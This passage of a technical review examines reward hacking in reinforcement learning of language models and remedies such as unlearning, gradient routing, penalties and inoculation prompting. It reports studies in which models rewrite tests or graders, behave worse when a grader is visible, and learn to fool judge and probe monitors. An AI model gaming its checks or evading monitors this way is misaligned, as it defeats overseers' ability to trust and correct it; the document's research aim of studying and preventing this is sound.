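The probability itself then grows at the rate $hD\,p^2(1-p)^2$. Integrating from a starting value $p_0$ gives the time until the agent chooses the harmful action half the time:

$$T = \frac{1}{hD}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

In units of $1/(hD)$, the act takes about 13 to return from a starting probability of 10%, 108 from 1% and 1,013 from 0.1%. Making the act ten times rarer delays its return roughly tenfold, but the act always returns if training continues long enough.

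The behaviour returns slowly mainly because the agent rarely attempts it, so training has little to reinforce. An agent that starts at 0.1% takes over nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%, although its logit has to rise only about 1.5 times as far (6.9 rather than 4.6). Growth is therefore slow at first and sudden later, a pattern that *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls rich-get-richer. The agent that starts at 0.1% spends half of that time getting to 0.2%, and nine-tenths of it below 1%. A developer who tested it halfway through would probably conclude that the edit was still working.

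NPO may leave an agent in this position by design, because it nearly stops lowering an output's probability once that output is a hundred times rarer than before. If a habit that appeared half the time also became a hundred times rarer, it would still appear in one attempt in 200 and return after about 210 units. This comparison is rough because NPO tracks the probability of recorded outputs rather than of a habit.

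### What finite sampling and GRPO change

The equation averages over infinitely many attempts, but a real agent makes a limited number. A low enough probability can therefore prevent the act from returning, but longer training requires a lower probability.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes reinforcement learning with over 100 million attempts in four weeks. If every attempt gave the agent an opportunity to misbehave, an act with a probability of one in ten million would happen about ten times. So few successes would barely move the logit at an ordinary learning rate, so the act might not return within the run. But a safety test could not establish that the act was this rare. A thousand episodes without misbehaviour are compatible with a true rate of 0.3%, from which the act would return in about 340 units.

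The behaviour returns sooner under GRPO because, as in the insider-trading example, the only success in a group of eight gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.65, however small the extra profit. While harmful attempts are rare, GRPO with groups of $G$ therefore acts like the plain update with $D$ replaced by $\sqrt{G-1}$. With very large groups, the logit moves at the rate $h\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which falls much more slowly as $p$ shrinks than the rate under the plain update. The table gives the return times for this two-action example in units of $1/h$, taking $D = 1$ for the plain update.

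| Starting probability | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| 1% | 108 | 44 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 387 | 63 |

Small groups still delay relearning. If the agent starts with a 0.1% probability of attempting the harmful behaviour, over 99% of groups of eight samples contain no attempt and so give no training signal about it.

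A penalty for drifting from the edited model could turn the delay into prevention. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the plain update settles where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{D/\beta}$$

If the harmful action starts at a probability of 0.1% and $D = 1$, its probability levels off at about 0.7% when $\beta = 0.5$, but at 96% when $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty also limits everything else the agent could learn, which is one reason a developer might weaken or omit it.

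The calculation also shows why relearning tests can mislead. Tang and Khanna's models went back to lying after ten steps of fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning data contained the lies. Reward training provides no such examples, so a model that relearns lying from examples in minutes might still behave well under reward for a long time if it almost never lies on its own.

### Traits that spread together

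The two-action agent has one logit and nothing else to learn. In a real network, one behaviour can rise because training rewards another.

Biologists describe something similar with the Price equation. Suppose a round of training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor $w$, which is larger for responses that earn more. Let $s$ measure how strongly a response shows some trait. The average level of the trait then changes by

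$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$$

The covariance is positive if responses with the trait earn more on average than responses without it. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in mean $w$ between the two kinds of response. The factor $p(1-p)$ appears here and in the return-time calculation because selection requires variation in the trait.

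The equation applies even when the reward does not measure the trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a simple policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the action, not on the trait, but the trait was correlated with that quality. Under GRPO, positively correlated traits increased and negatively correlated ones decreased. Removing the explicit reward for a harmful act may therefore not be enough to prevent it. If agents that mislead their managers also tend to earn higher profits, training on profit alone will favour agents that mislead.

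Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Training can make this strategy more common in any environment, whereas a trick that exploits one shop's software becomes more common only when the agent trains in that shop.

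Making a general tendency rare through an edit may not stop further training from bringing it back. In the mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking came to dominate even from a lower starting probability if the training was varied enough. With starting probability and training variety both on logarithmic scales, the boundary between cases where reward-seeking dominated and cases where it didn't was roughly a straight line. So a developer who makes the tendency a hundred times rarer could lose the benefit by adding more kinds of task. This is a toy model, and nobody has measured where the boundary lies after a real edit.

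### Behaviours that return without being tried

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing Sondej's advice in *Behavioral Couplings*. They first trained language models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 invented documents about a character with two habits. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, the models showed almost no sign of either habit.

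Hahm and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 answers in the rubber-duck style, none of which was meant to show the second habit. The models learned the style and also began urging users to let their friendships fade. Across three characters and two models, the second habit appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. The same fine-tuning left it at 0% in models that had not seen the documents.

This result exposes a gap in the argument that training reinforces only what a model already tries. The second habit had a measured rate of 0% before the fine-tuning, which never targeted it. It emerged because the documents had linked it to something the fine-tuning did target. The fine-tuning was supervised training on examples, but reward training also changes weights that many behaviours share, so it could plausibly have the same effect.

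When the second habit was unlearned with NPO before the fine-tuning, the models still learned the first habit, but the second stayed at 0% for all three characters. This is the most direct support for removing a tendency before further training, and it suggests that NPO had a useful effect even though the models weren't showing the habit when it was applied.

The incentive in this test was weak, however, because the fine-tuning tended to bring out the second habit but did not reward the model for showing it. Each rate also comes from 100 answers to only ten questions, which probed the same habit as the forget set. Hahm and colleagues do not report whether other ways of bringing out the second habit still worked after the edit. Before the edit, instructing the models to adopt the first habit brought out the second in 45% to 56% of answers.

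The developer also has to know which habit to unlearn, which is why Hahm and colleagues call the result a proof of principle. That habit can be hard to find because one habit can be linked to another through a third. When the researchers added documents about a second character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky, training on the rubber-duck style made the model recommend whisky in 64% of answers, even though no document had described the style and the whisky together.

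### A few hacks before reward training

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a few bad examples remain. Their models had to reach a target number by combining given numbers. Each model could edit two files, one containing its answer and the other the test that checked it. The reward depended mainly on passing the test, so a model could hack the reward by rewriting the test or changing the problem.

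When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on this reward with GRPO, only two learned to hack. They then took models that had not learned to hack and fine-tuned them on 15,599 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reward training. About 1.2% of these solutions were hacks, which the filter missed because it checked only whether the test passed. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but the susceptible ones began to within 100 steps of reward training. Qwen2.5-7B ended with a hacking rate above 96%, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

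Another experiment used 2,000 examples each time, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three small models began hacking later with 5% hacks than with 10% or 20%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the percentage changed only the delay, and hacking reached about 80% in every case, much as the two-action calculation would predict. But the two Qwen models levelled off at about 19% and 40% with 5% hacks, compared with 45% to 52% at the higher percentages.

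The calculation treats $D$ as fixed, so it cannot produce this difference. In the number game, $D$ shrinks as the model gets better at solving problems honestly. If a hack always passes and an honest attempt passes with probability $q$, then $D = 1 - q$. Under the plain update, hacking would take about four and a half times as long to return at $q = 0.78$ as it would if honest attempts always failed. A delay could therefore become lasting protection if the agent learns an honest way to earn the reward in the meantime. Learning one does not guarantee protection, since some models abandoned correct solutions once they had learned to hack.

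Khalifa and colleagues also removed every hack from the examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout the reward training, even though it would still have earned reward. The model solved about 78% of problems without hacking, more than under any other remedy they tried. Unlearning tries to imitate this condition, in which the model never learned from the hacks.

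That supports Sondej's side, with one important exception. Qwen2.5-3B learned to hack without seeing any examples. It changed the target number to match a sum it could do, whereas the 7B model that had seen o4-mini's hacks rewrote the test. An edit that completely removed test rewriting would still leave the agent able to change the target number. In the calculation, the agent has many harmful actions, and the edit lowers the starting probability of only those represented in the forget set.

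### Changing the reward during training

Unlearning lowers the starting probability $p_0$ of the harmful act, while a penalty during training changes $D$. If the penalty makes $D$ negative, training makes the act rarer whatever $p_0$ is.

Khalifa and colleagues tested this by deducting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 whenever they detected a hack. With a deduction of $c$, the advantage of hacking becomes

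$$D = 1 - c - q$$

A deduction of 0.25 makes hacking the worse choice once the model solves over 75% of problems honestly, and a deduction of 0.75 lowers that threshold to 25%. Even the largest deduction left a hack worth more than an honest failure. All three deductions brought hacking below 20% in Qwen2.5-7B, the larger ones more effectively, and the model's honest success kept improving. Telling the model in its prompt not to touch the tests reduced hacking faster, but honest success fell to zero with the stricter wording and stayed near 40% with the milder one.

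This is good evidence for Roger's view that developers should penalise the behaviour and improve the environments. But hacks are easy to detect in the number game, because every hack changes a file and comparing the files reveals it. If a detector catches only a fraction $d$ of hacks, the average deduction falls to $dc$, and the hacks it misses keep their full reward.

### When a rare attempt fails

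In the number game, an agent gains from hacking whether or not other agents hack. Some misbehaviour benefits an agent only if enough others join in, and suppressing that kind can do more than delay it.

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had eight agents decide at the same time whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that did not collude kept what they had. The agents then saw everyone's choices and played again, for three rounds in all. Like Cahyono's agents, they learned from the history in their prompts while their weights stayed the same.

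Some versions were first trained against collusion. When success required four colluders, this training lowered the starting collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and to 35.7% with GRPO. Collusion then rose again over the rounds when two or four colluders were enough. When six or eight were needed, early failures reduced collusion, often to nearly zero.

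So $D$ is negative when colluders are rare and positive once they are common. If eight agents decide independently and each colludes 35.7% of the time, four or more will collude in about 31% of first rounds, compared with 98% at the untrained rate. After training against collusion, the group therefore had a fair chance of failing to collude at first and giving up, although collusion still recovered on average. The rates are imprecise because each appears to come from only 56 decisions, made by eight agents in one round of each of seven games.

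Han and colleagues also found that trained behaviour can erode even when this lowers the agent's reward. They trained a small model to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, then gave it easy problems it could solve without the tool. After five rounds, tool use on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, below the 24.8% of the model without the tool-use training. A correct answer to a hard problem was worth 5 points, and the penalty for using the tool was half a point larger than for working without it. Based on the reported averages, the trained agent's reward per hard problem fell from about 2.47 to 1.97 points. It had carried the habit of working without the tool over from the easy problems to the hard ones, although the lengthening history may also have made it worse at mathematics.

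### Behaving only where someone checks

Roger's worry about behaviour that depends on being checked has some support. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst reward environments they could find. The model hacked and cheated on graded tasks, but it was no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. However, the researchers could get it to help with such things when they told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible.

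This model misbehaved where it detected a grader, which is the reverse of the condition Roger described. But both cases depend on a model learning to act differently in settings it can distinguish. A developer who tested such a model in ordinary conversation would find almost nothing to unlearn, and a forget set built from those conversations would leave out the misbehaviour.

The effect of the penalties that Khalifa and colleagues used partly carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems where no penalty had been applied. Cheating there usually meant writing in the answers to the visible tests, which a comparison of files would not catch. Of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% involved cheating before any of this training, 38% after reward training without a penalty, and 15% after training with the strongest penalty. The model therefore seems to have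 learned something broader than leaving the test file alone, but much of the cheating remained where the detector had not been used.

Roger ended by asking for training that would keep a good behaviour from wearing away as a model trains on other things, which the comment calls anti-erosion training. Sondej thought that erosion was a sign that an edit had disabled the bad behaviour without removing it, so methods that resist deliberate relearning should help prevent erosion too.

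OpenAI has since tried mixing a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into its usual reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the resulting model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and harmful fine-tuning eroded the new traits less than it otherwise would have. Unlike unlearning, which ends before the ordinary rewards begin, this training runs alongside them. A developer could also let the bad behaviour form in weights that can later be removed, so that the removal does not have to survive further training that rewards the behaviour.

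## Reward hacking confined to weights that are then removed

Suppose a developer suspects that a training environment rewards cheating but can't find every way to cheat in it. One option is to let the model learn to cheat, but only in a group of weights that the developer deletes before releasing the model.

### Choosing where a model learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control which weights learn from which examples. In its simplest form, it multiplies each update by a mask:

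$$\Delta\theta_j \propto -m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

Here $L(x)$ is the loss on example $x$ and $\theta_j$ is one weight. The example updates the weight as usual if the mask $m_j(x)$ is 1 and does not change it if the mask is 0. The mask affects only learning, so the whole network still produces every output. After training, the developer deletes the weights that the unwanted examples updated.

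In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. They used gradient routing to direct much of what the model learned from those stories into extra neurons, which they then deleted. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing removed more of the model's skill at predicting such stories than discarding the labelled ones and training from scratch. The skill was also harder to restore by retraining on 64 forest stories. When they labelled every forest story, discarding them all was the method most robust to retraining, and gradient routing was no more robust than RMU after accounting for the general damage gradient routing did to the model.

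Cloud and colleagues explain the advantage with incomplete labels by a hypothesis they call absorption, in which training on labelled examples builds features in the chosen region. Those features also help to predict similar unlabelled examples, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. For example, when they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal activations, that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

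Absorption would matter most where a supervisor can check only part of what an agent does. Cloud and colleagues tested this in a grid of 25 squares, where the agent should go to a diamond and avoid a ghost. The supervisor could identify only some of the squares, and the agent could see which ones. When the agent was penalised for reaching identified ghosts, it learned to avoid those and seek out nearby ghosts that the supervisor could not identify, which is the kind of behaviour Roger worried about. With gradient routing, they instead trained one module on identified diamonds and another on identified ghosts. Using only the diamond module, the agent did about as well with 5% of squares identifiable as the alternative methods did with 30%.

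### Two adapters

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to reward hacking in language models. Its method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two small groups of neurons, called adapters, to every layer. The retain adapter is meant to learn the intended skills, and the forget adapter is meant to learn the hacks. Together they add about 0.7% to the number of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

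Both adapters are active while the model attempts a task, and a monitor checks each attempt for signs of hacking. Training updates both adapters on unflagged attempts, but on flagged ones it updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. The doubling makes up for the blocked update to the other adapter. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged hacks less than unflagged ones, so flagging would in effect penalize them.

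GRAFT also changes how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose a group contains two flagged hacks and one honest success, which each earn a reward of 1, and one honest failure, which earns 0. Ordinary GRPO would subtract the group mean of 0.75, giving the honest success an advantage of +0.58 and the failure −1.73. The retain adapter learns only from those two attempts, so on balance training would push it away from what the model had just tried. GRAFT instead subtracts the mean of the unflagged attempts, 0.5, which gives the honest success +1.15 and the failure −1.15. Each hack also gets +1.15, so training gives the model no incentive to hide its hacks from the monitor.

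Finally, a small share of the training uses the retain adapter alone, because the finished model will run that way. This anchor training takes place in a separate environment that does not allow hacks.

### Results in the number game

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in the number game from Khalifa and colleagues. They first fine-tuned the model on the same slightly contaminated solutions, and it then hacked in 4.7% of attempts. The monitor caught every hack of the crudest type but none of the subtler types.

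With no intervention, the model came to use the crude hack in most attempts, and two of the three runs collapsed. A penalty for flagged attempts eliminated the crude hack, but the model then used a subtler one in about 26% of attempts. A developer who saw only the monitor's reports might have concluded that this model was honest.

With GRAFT, the model used the crude hack in up to 38% of attempts during training. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, it used hacks of any type in 1.6% of attempts, and the share of problems it solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than before reward training. Without routing, when both adapters learned from every attempt, deleting one still left a hacking rate of about 22%.

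GRAFT's advantage depended on the environment. In a version where only half of the prompts allowed hacking, *inoculation prompting* did as well as GRAFT. This method trains the model with an instruction that permits exploiting the loophole, then drops the instruction before release. Like GRAFT, it lets the model earn the reward by hacking, but it tries to tie the hacking to the instruction rather than to a set of weights.

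Ward and colleagues also gave the trained models two sets of programming problems with editable tests. The table shows percentages, and each hacking rate is the sum of the rates they report for separate types of hack.

| Training | HumanEval: hacks | HumanEval: solved | LeetCode: hacks | LeetCode: hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 1 | 61 | 12 | 29 |
| Number game, no intervention | 29 | 45 | 63 | 20 |
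| Number game, penalty | 7 | 71 | 39 | 26 |
| Number game, inoculation prompting | 6 | 61 | 25 | 26 |
| Number game, GRAFT | 1 | 69 | 10 | 31 |
| Anchor environment only | 1 | 75 | 9 | 46 |

GRAFT was the only method applied to the number game that did not increase hacking on these problems. But training only in the hack-free anchor environment gave the best results in the table. It led on both LeetCode and HumanEval, though the LeetCode result is unsurprising because the anchor environment consisted of LeetCode problems. It only slightly improved performance on the number game, so GRAFT has the advantage when a developer needs a skill that only the flawed environment teaches.

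### Six toy tasks and a larger model

The other reinforcement learning tests used SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, in six simple environments. In one, the model answers questions about household objects and earns extra reward for using certain filler words, most of which the monitor detects. Without any intervention, the model produced both detected and undetected hacking. When flagged answers were penalised or filtered out of the training data, it still hacked at high rates, and almost all of the hacking was undetected. GRAFT led to the least hacking of all the methods tested, though it often led to worse performance on the intended task than the penalty did.

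These environments had no natural hack-free counterpart, so Ward and colleagues used the same tasks for anchor training and penalised flagged attempts there. A fifth of the training therefore put some pressure on the retain adapter to avoid the monitor. Without anchor training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six environments.

GRAFT often reduced hacking substantially even when the monitor missed hacks at random and flagged only a tenth of the detectable ones. The type of hack the monitor could detect mattered more. In an addition task, swapping the detectable and undetectable types left the finished model hacking about 60% of the time.

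GRAFT can also fail because it leaves the reward unchanged. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model could not easily tell which prompts allowed hacking, so it tried to hack on all of them. It almost never sorted a list, so training had almost no honest attempts to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better there because it made honest attempts more worthwhile.

Ward and colleagues then applied the method to ordinary fine-tuning, in which Qwen3-32B imitated recorded work on programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When a prompt told the models to look for exploits, the GRAFT model hacked in none of 99 new tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained only on honest recordings and about 80% for the version without routing. Without that prompt, the models trained with most methods hacked in fewer than 5% of tasks, and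 the version without routing solved more tasks than the GRAFT model. Each result comes from one training run.

### Why deletion might succeed

Unlearning methods have to find a behaviour after training has spread it through the network, and the experiments on hazardous knowledge show how much they can miss. With GRAFT, the developer decides in advance where the flagged behaviour will form. Hacking learned in the weights that will later be removed also obtains the reward, so training puts less pressure on the remaining weights to learn to hack.

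Undetected hacks still update the retain adapter too. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why the adapter may learn little from them. One is that the model rarely tries them. Once the crude hack earns full reward in most attempts, a subtler hack earns no more, so GRPO does little to reinforce it. This fits the number game, where the subtler hacks never became common. A penalty has the opposite effect because it makes the subtler hack the one that earns the most reward.

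In some of the toy environments, however, the model kept using undetected hacks throughout training, yet the finished model rarely hacked. The forget adapter may have already made those hacks likely, so that each one caused only a small update, which is similar to how inoculation prompting is supposed to work. Alternatively, the forget adapter may have absorbed most of each update. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, because the updates to the two adapters did not clearly differ in size in exploratory tests. GRAFT works in these experiments, but nobody has established why, so it is hard to predict when it will fail.

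### When the same reward comes back

None of the experiments continued training after deleting the forget adapter. The incentive did persist in one form, because the number game's prompts still offered the finished model a reward only if the test passed. The model mostly solved the problems honestly anyway. But if its owner resumed training on the same reward, each successful hack would update the remaining weights.

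Even perfect removal would give limited protection. At best, it would return the model to its state before it learned to hack, and from that state the model learned to hack within a single 200-step training run. By the return-time calculation, starting from 1.6% instead of 4.7% makes the relapse take less than three times as long. The model's greater skill at solving tasks honestly would slow the relapse further but probably not prevent it.

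A developer could keep a copy of the full model, do all further training with both adapters and the monitor in place, and delete the forget adapter again before each release. This would protect the model during planned training, but not if the agent, like Cahyono's, learns from its own rewards after release.

Gradient routing experiments from 2024 give a little evidence about relearning from examples. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology into part of a 700-million-parameter model and deleted that part. They then repaired the model with ordinary text and retrained it for 20 steps on two passages from the hazardous-biology forget set. Its loss remained 0.18 above the original level on other biology passages and 0.03 above it on ordinary text, so some of the knowledge was harder to recover. But the loss had risen by 1.69 just after the deletion, so most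 of the initial effect was temporary.

### Routing without labels

GRAFT needs a monitor that recognises at least some hacks. In 2026, an independent researcher tried to replace the monitor with a steering vector, a direction in a model's activations computed from a few pairs of hacking and honest solutions. Solutions that pointed in the hacking direction would update only the disposable adapter.

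The method's apparent success was due to a flaw in the set-up. Routing reduced hacking in the released model from 32% to 0%, but a direction computed from sentences about vampires and werewolves also reduced it to 0%, and a random direction reduced it to 9%. To save time, the researcher had inserted ready-made hacks from another model into the early training, but no ready-made honest solutions. Almost any meaningful direction could separate the inserted text from the model's own, so the direction used did not have to distinguish hacks from honest solutions.

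Once the model had to generate everything itself, no steering vector identified hacks well enough to guide the routing. On a score that mainly rewards avoiding false alarms, the best vector made without labels reached 0.45 out of 1, and the vampire vector reached 0.37. The researcher then dropped the routing and used the vectors only to set the adapters' starting weights. Deleting one adapter cut hacking from 53% to 19.5%. But with the vector's sign reversed, which should have protected the wrong adapter, the released model hacked 22% of the time. The difference between 19.5% and 22% could be chance, so the vector's direction may again have contributed little.

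Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, had more success with a direction computed from sentences about taking shortcuts, none of them about programming. It ranked a hacking attempt above an honest one 97% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style. Both results could be right. The independent researcher tested the vectors at the first sign of hacking, when routing has to begin. A direction can rank attempts well overall but still raise many false alarms while hacks are rare. The models and training set-ups also differed.

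GRAFT's own evidence avoids the problem with inserted hacks, because its models came up with their own hacks during reinforcement learning. But its monitors were simple rules that never flagged honest work, and a monitor for real tasks would probably miss some hacks and flag some honest work.

### Penalising, screening and inoculating

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared simpler remedies on Qwen3-4B in *Steering RL Training*. The model solved programming problems but could replace the function that graded its answers. It hacked 79% of the time after training with this loophole, compared with about 0% after training without it. They trained the model three times with each remedy.

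When the monitor was always right, penalising hacks kept the hacking rate near 0%. With screening, which drops flagged attempts from the update, the rate was 0.9%. Screening does not train the model to avoid hacking. Related behaviours, such as trying to replace the grader, kept increasing under it. With imperfect monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Penalties harmed programming skill more than screening did, because false alarms penalised honest solutions.

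Inoculation prompting protected inconsistently against hacking. Some runs produced models that rarely hacked without the prompt, while others produced models that hacked almost as much as those trained with no remedy. In the number game, Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation prompting nearly eliminated hacking in the released model, but honest success fell early in training and only partly recovered.

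*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, had less encouraging results for penalties. It used ten runs per condition and trained for twice as long. One monitor was a language model judge, and the other was a probe trained on unrelated data. Most runs still ended in hacking, whichever monitor the penalty was based on. The models learned to make their hacks look legitimate to the judge. They got past the probe by first exploiting its existing mistakes and later shifting their internal activations so that it no longer responded.

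Whether a model could learn to cause a monitor's mistakes mattered more than how often the monitor made them. Simulated monitors with random errors, right only 70% or 90% of the time, did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors can be tolerable because they can still leave hacking less rewarding than an honest attempt. A hack earned 3.5 points, and a model that learns to fool the monitor keeps them all. With random errors, a 90%-accurate monitor took away 3 points nine times in ten, leaving an average of 0.8. An honest attempt averaged about 1.25 when the model solved 35% of problems.

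Screening with the probe prevented the shift in activations but not the hacks the probe had missed from the start. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but increased the pressure on the model to evade detection. At the strongest setting, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues conclude that no remedy fully stopped the hacking without some loss of performance.

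These results support GRAFT's basic argument that a monitor works better when the model gains nothing by fooling it. But Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties were known to fail and did not measure how common such environments are. They also did not try GRAFT with a language model as the monitor, which many developers would use.

### Fixing the environment

Making honest success easier reduces reward hacking even if the loophole stays open. Wong and colleagues found that all unmonitored runs hacked on hard programming problems, but only 60% did on easier ones. Wu and Tang found similarly that Phi-4-mini hacked on hard problems but kept solving easier ones honestly. Phi-4-mini started hacking sooner when they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems, ended up hacking even on the easier set.

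Closing the loophole during training is more effective. Wu and Tang trained the same two models with and without permission to rewrite the grader, then measured hacking with that permission restored. The table also includes two penalties, one based on an AI judge and one on the shortcut direction.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks (%) | Phi-4-mini: solved (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: hacks (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: solved (%) |
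|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, no remedy | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Loophole open, AI judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Loophole open, shortcut direction | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Loophole closed | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The models trained with the loophole closed rarely used it when it was reopened, and they solved the most problems. They were still susceptible to the incentive, since the first row shows that the same models learn to hack when hacking is rewarded. Wu and Tang point out that restricting write permissions is generally simpler than intervening in a model's representations, and Khalifa and colleagues recommend making the grader read-only.

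The difficulty is finding the loopholes. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that leading models could hack 323 of 1,968 agent tasks (16%) without seeing the grader's code. In its remedy, one AI agent looks for exploits, another repairs them, and each repair is shared across tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found confirmed exploits in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, and argues that the search should be repeated after every repair.

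Developers also have to check that a repair works. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) tested using a language-model judge to decide whether a new test blocks a known exploit. When the researchers ran the tests, they found that 30 of the 61 approvals they could check were wrong. The judge reported seven hackable tasks as repaired, but only one was. A developer who trusted the judge would have returned the other six to training with a known exploit still earning reward.
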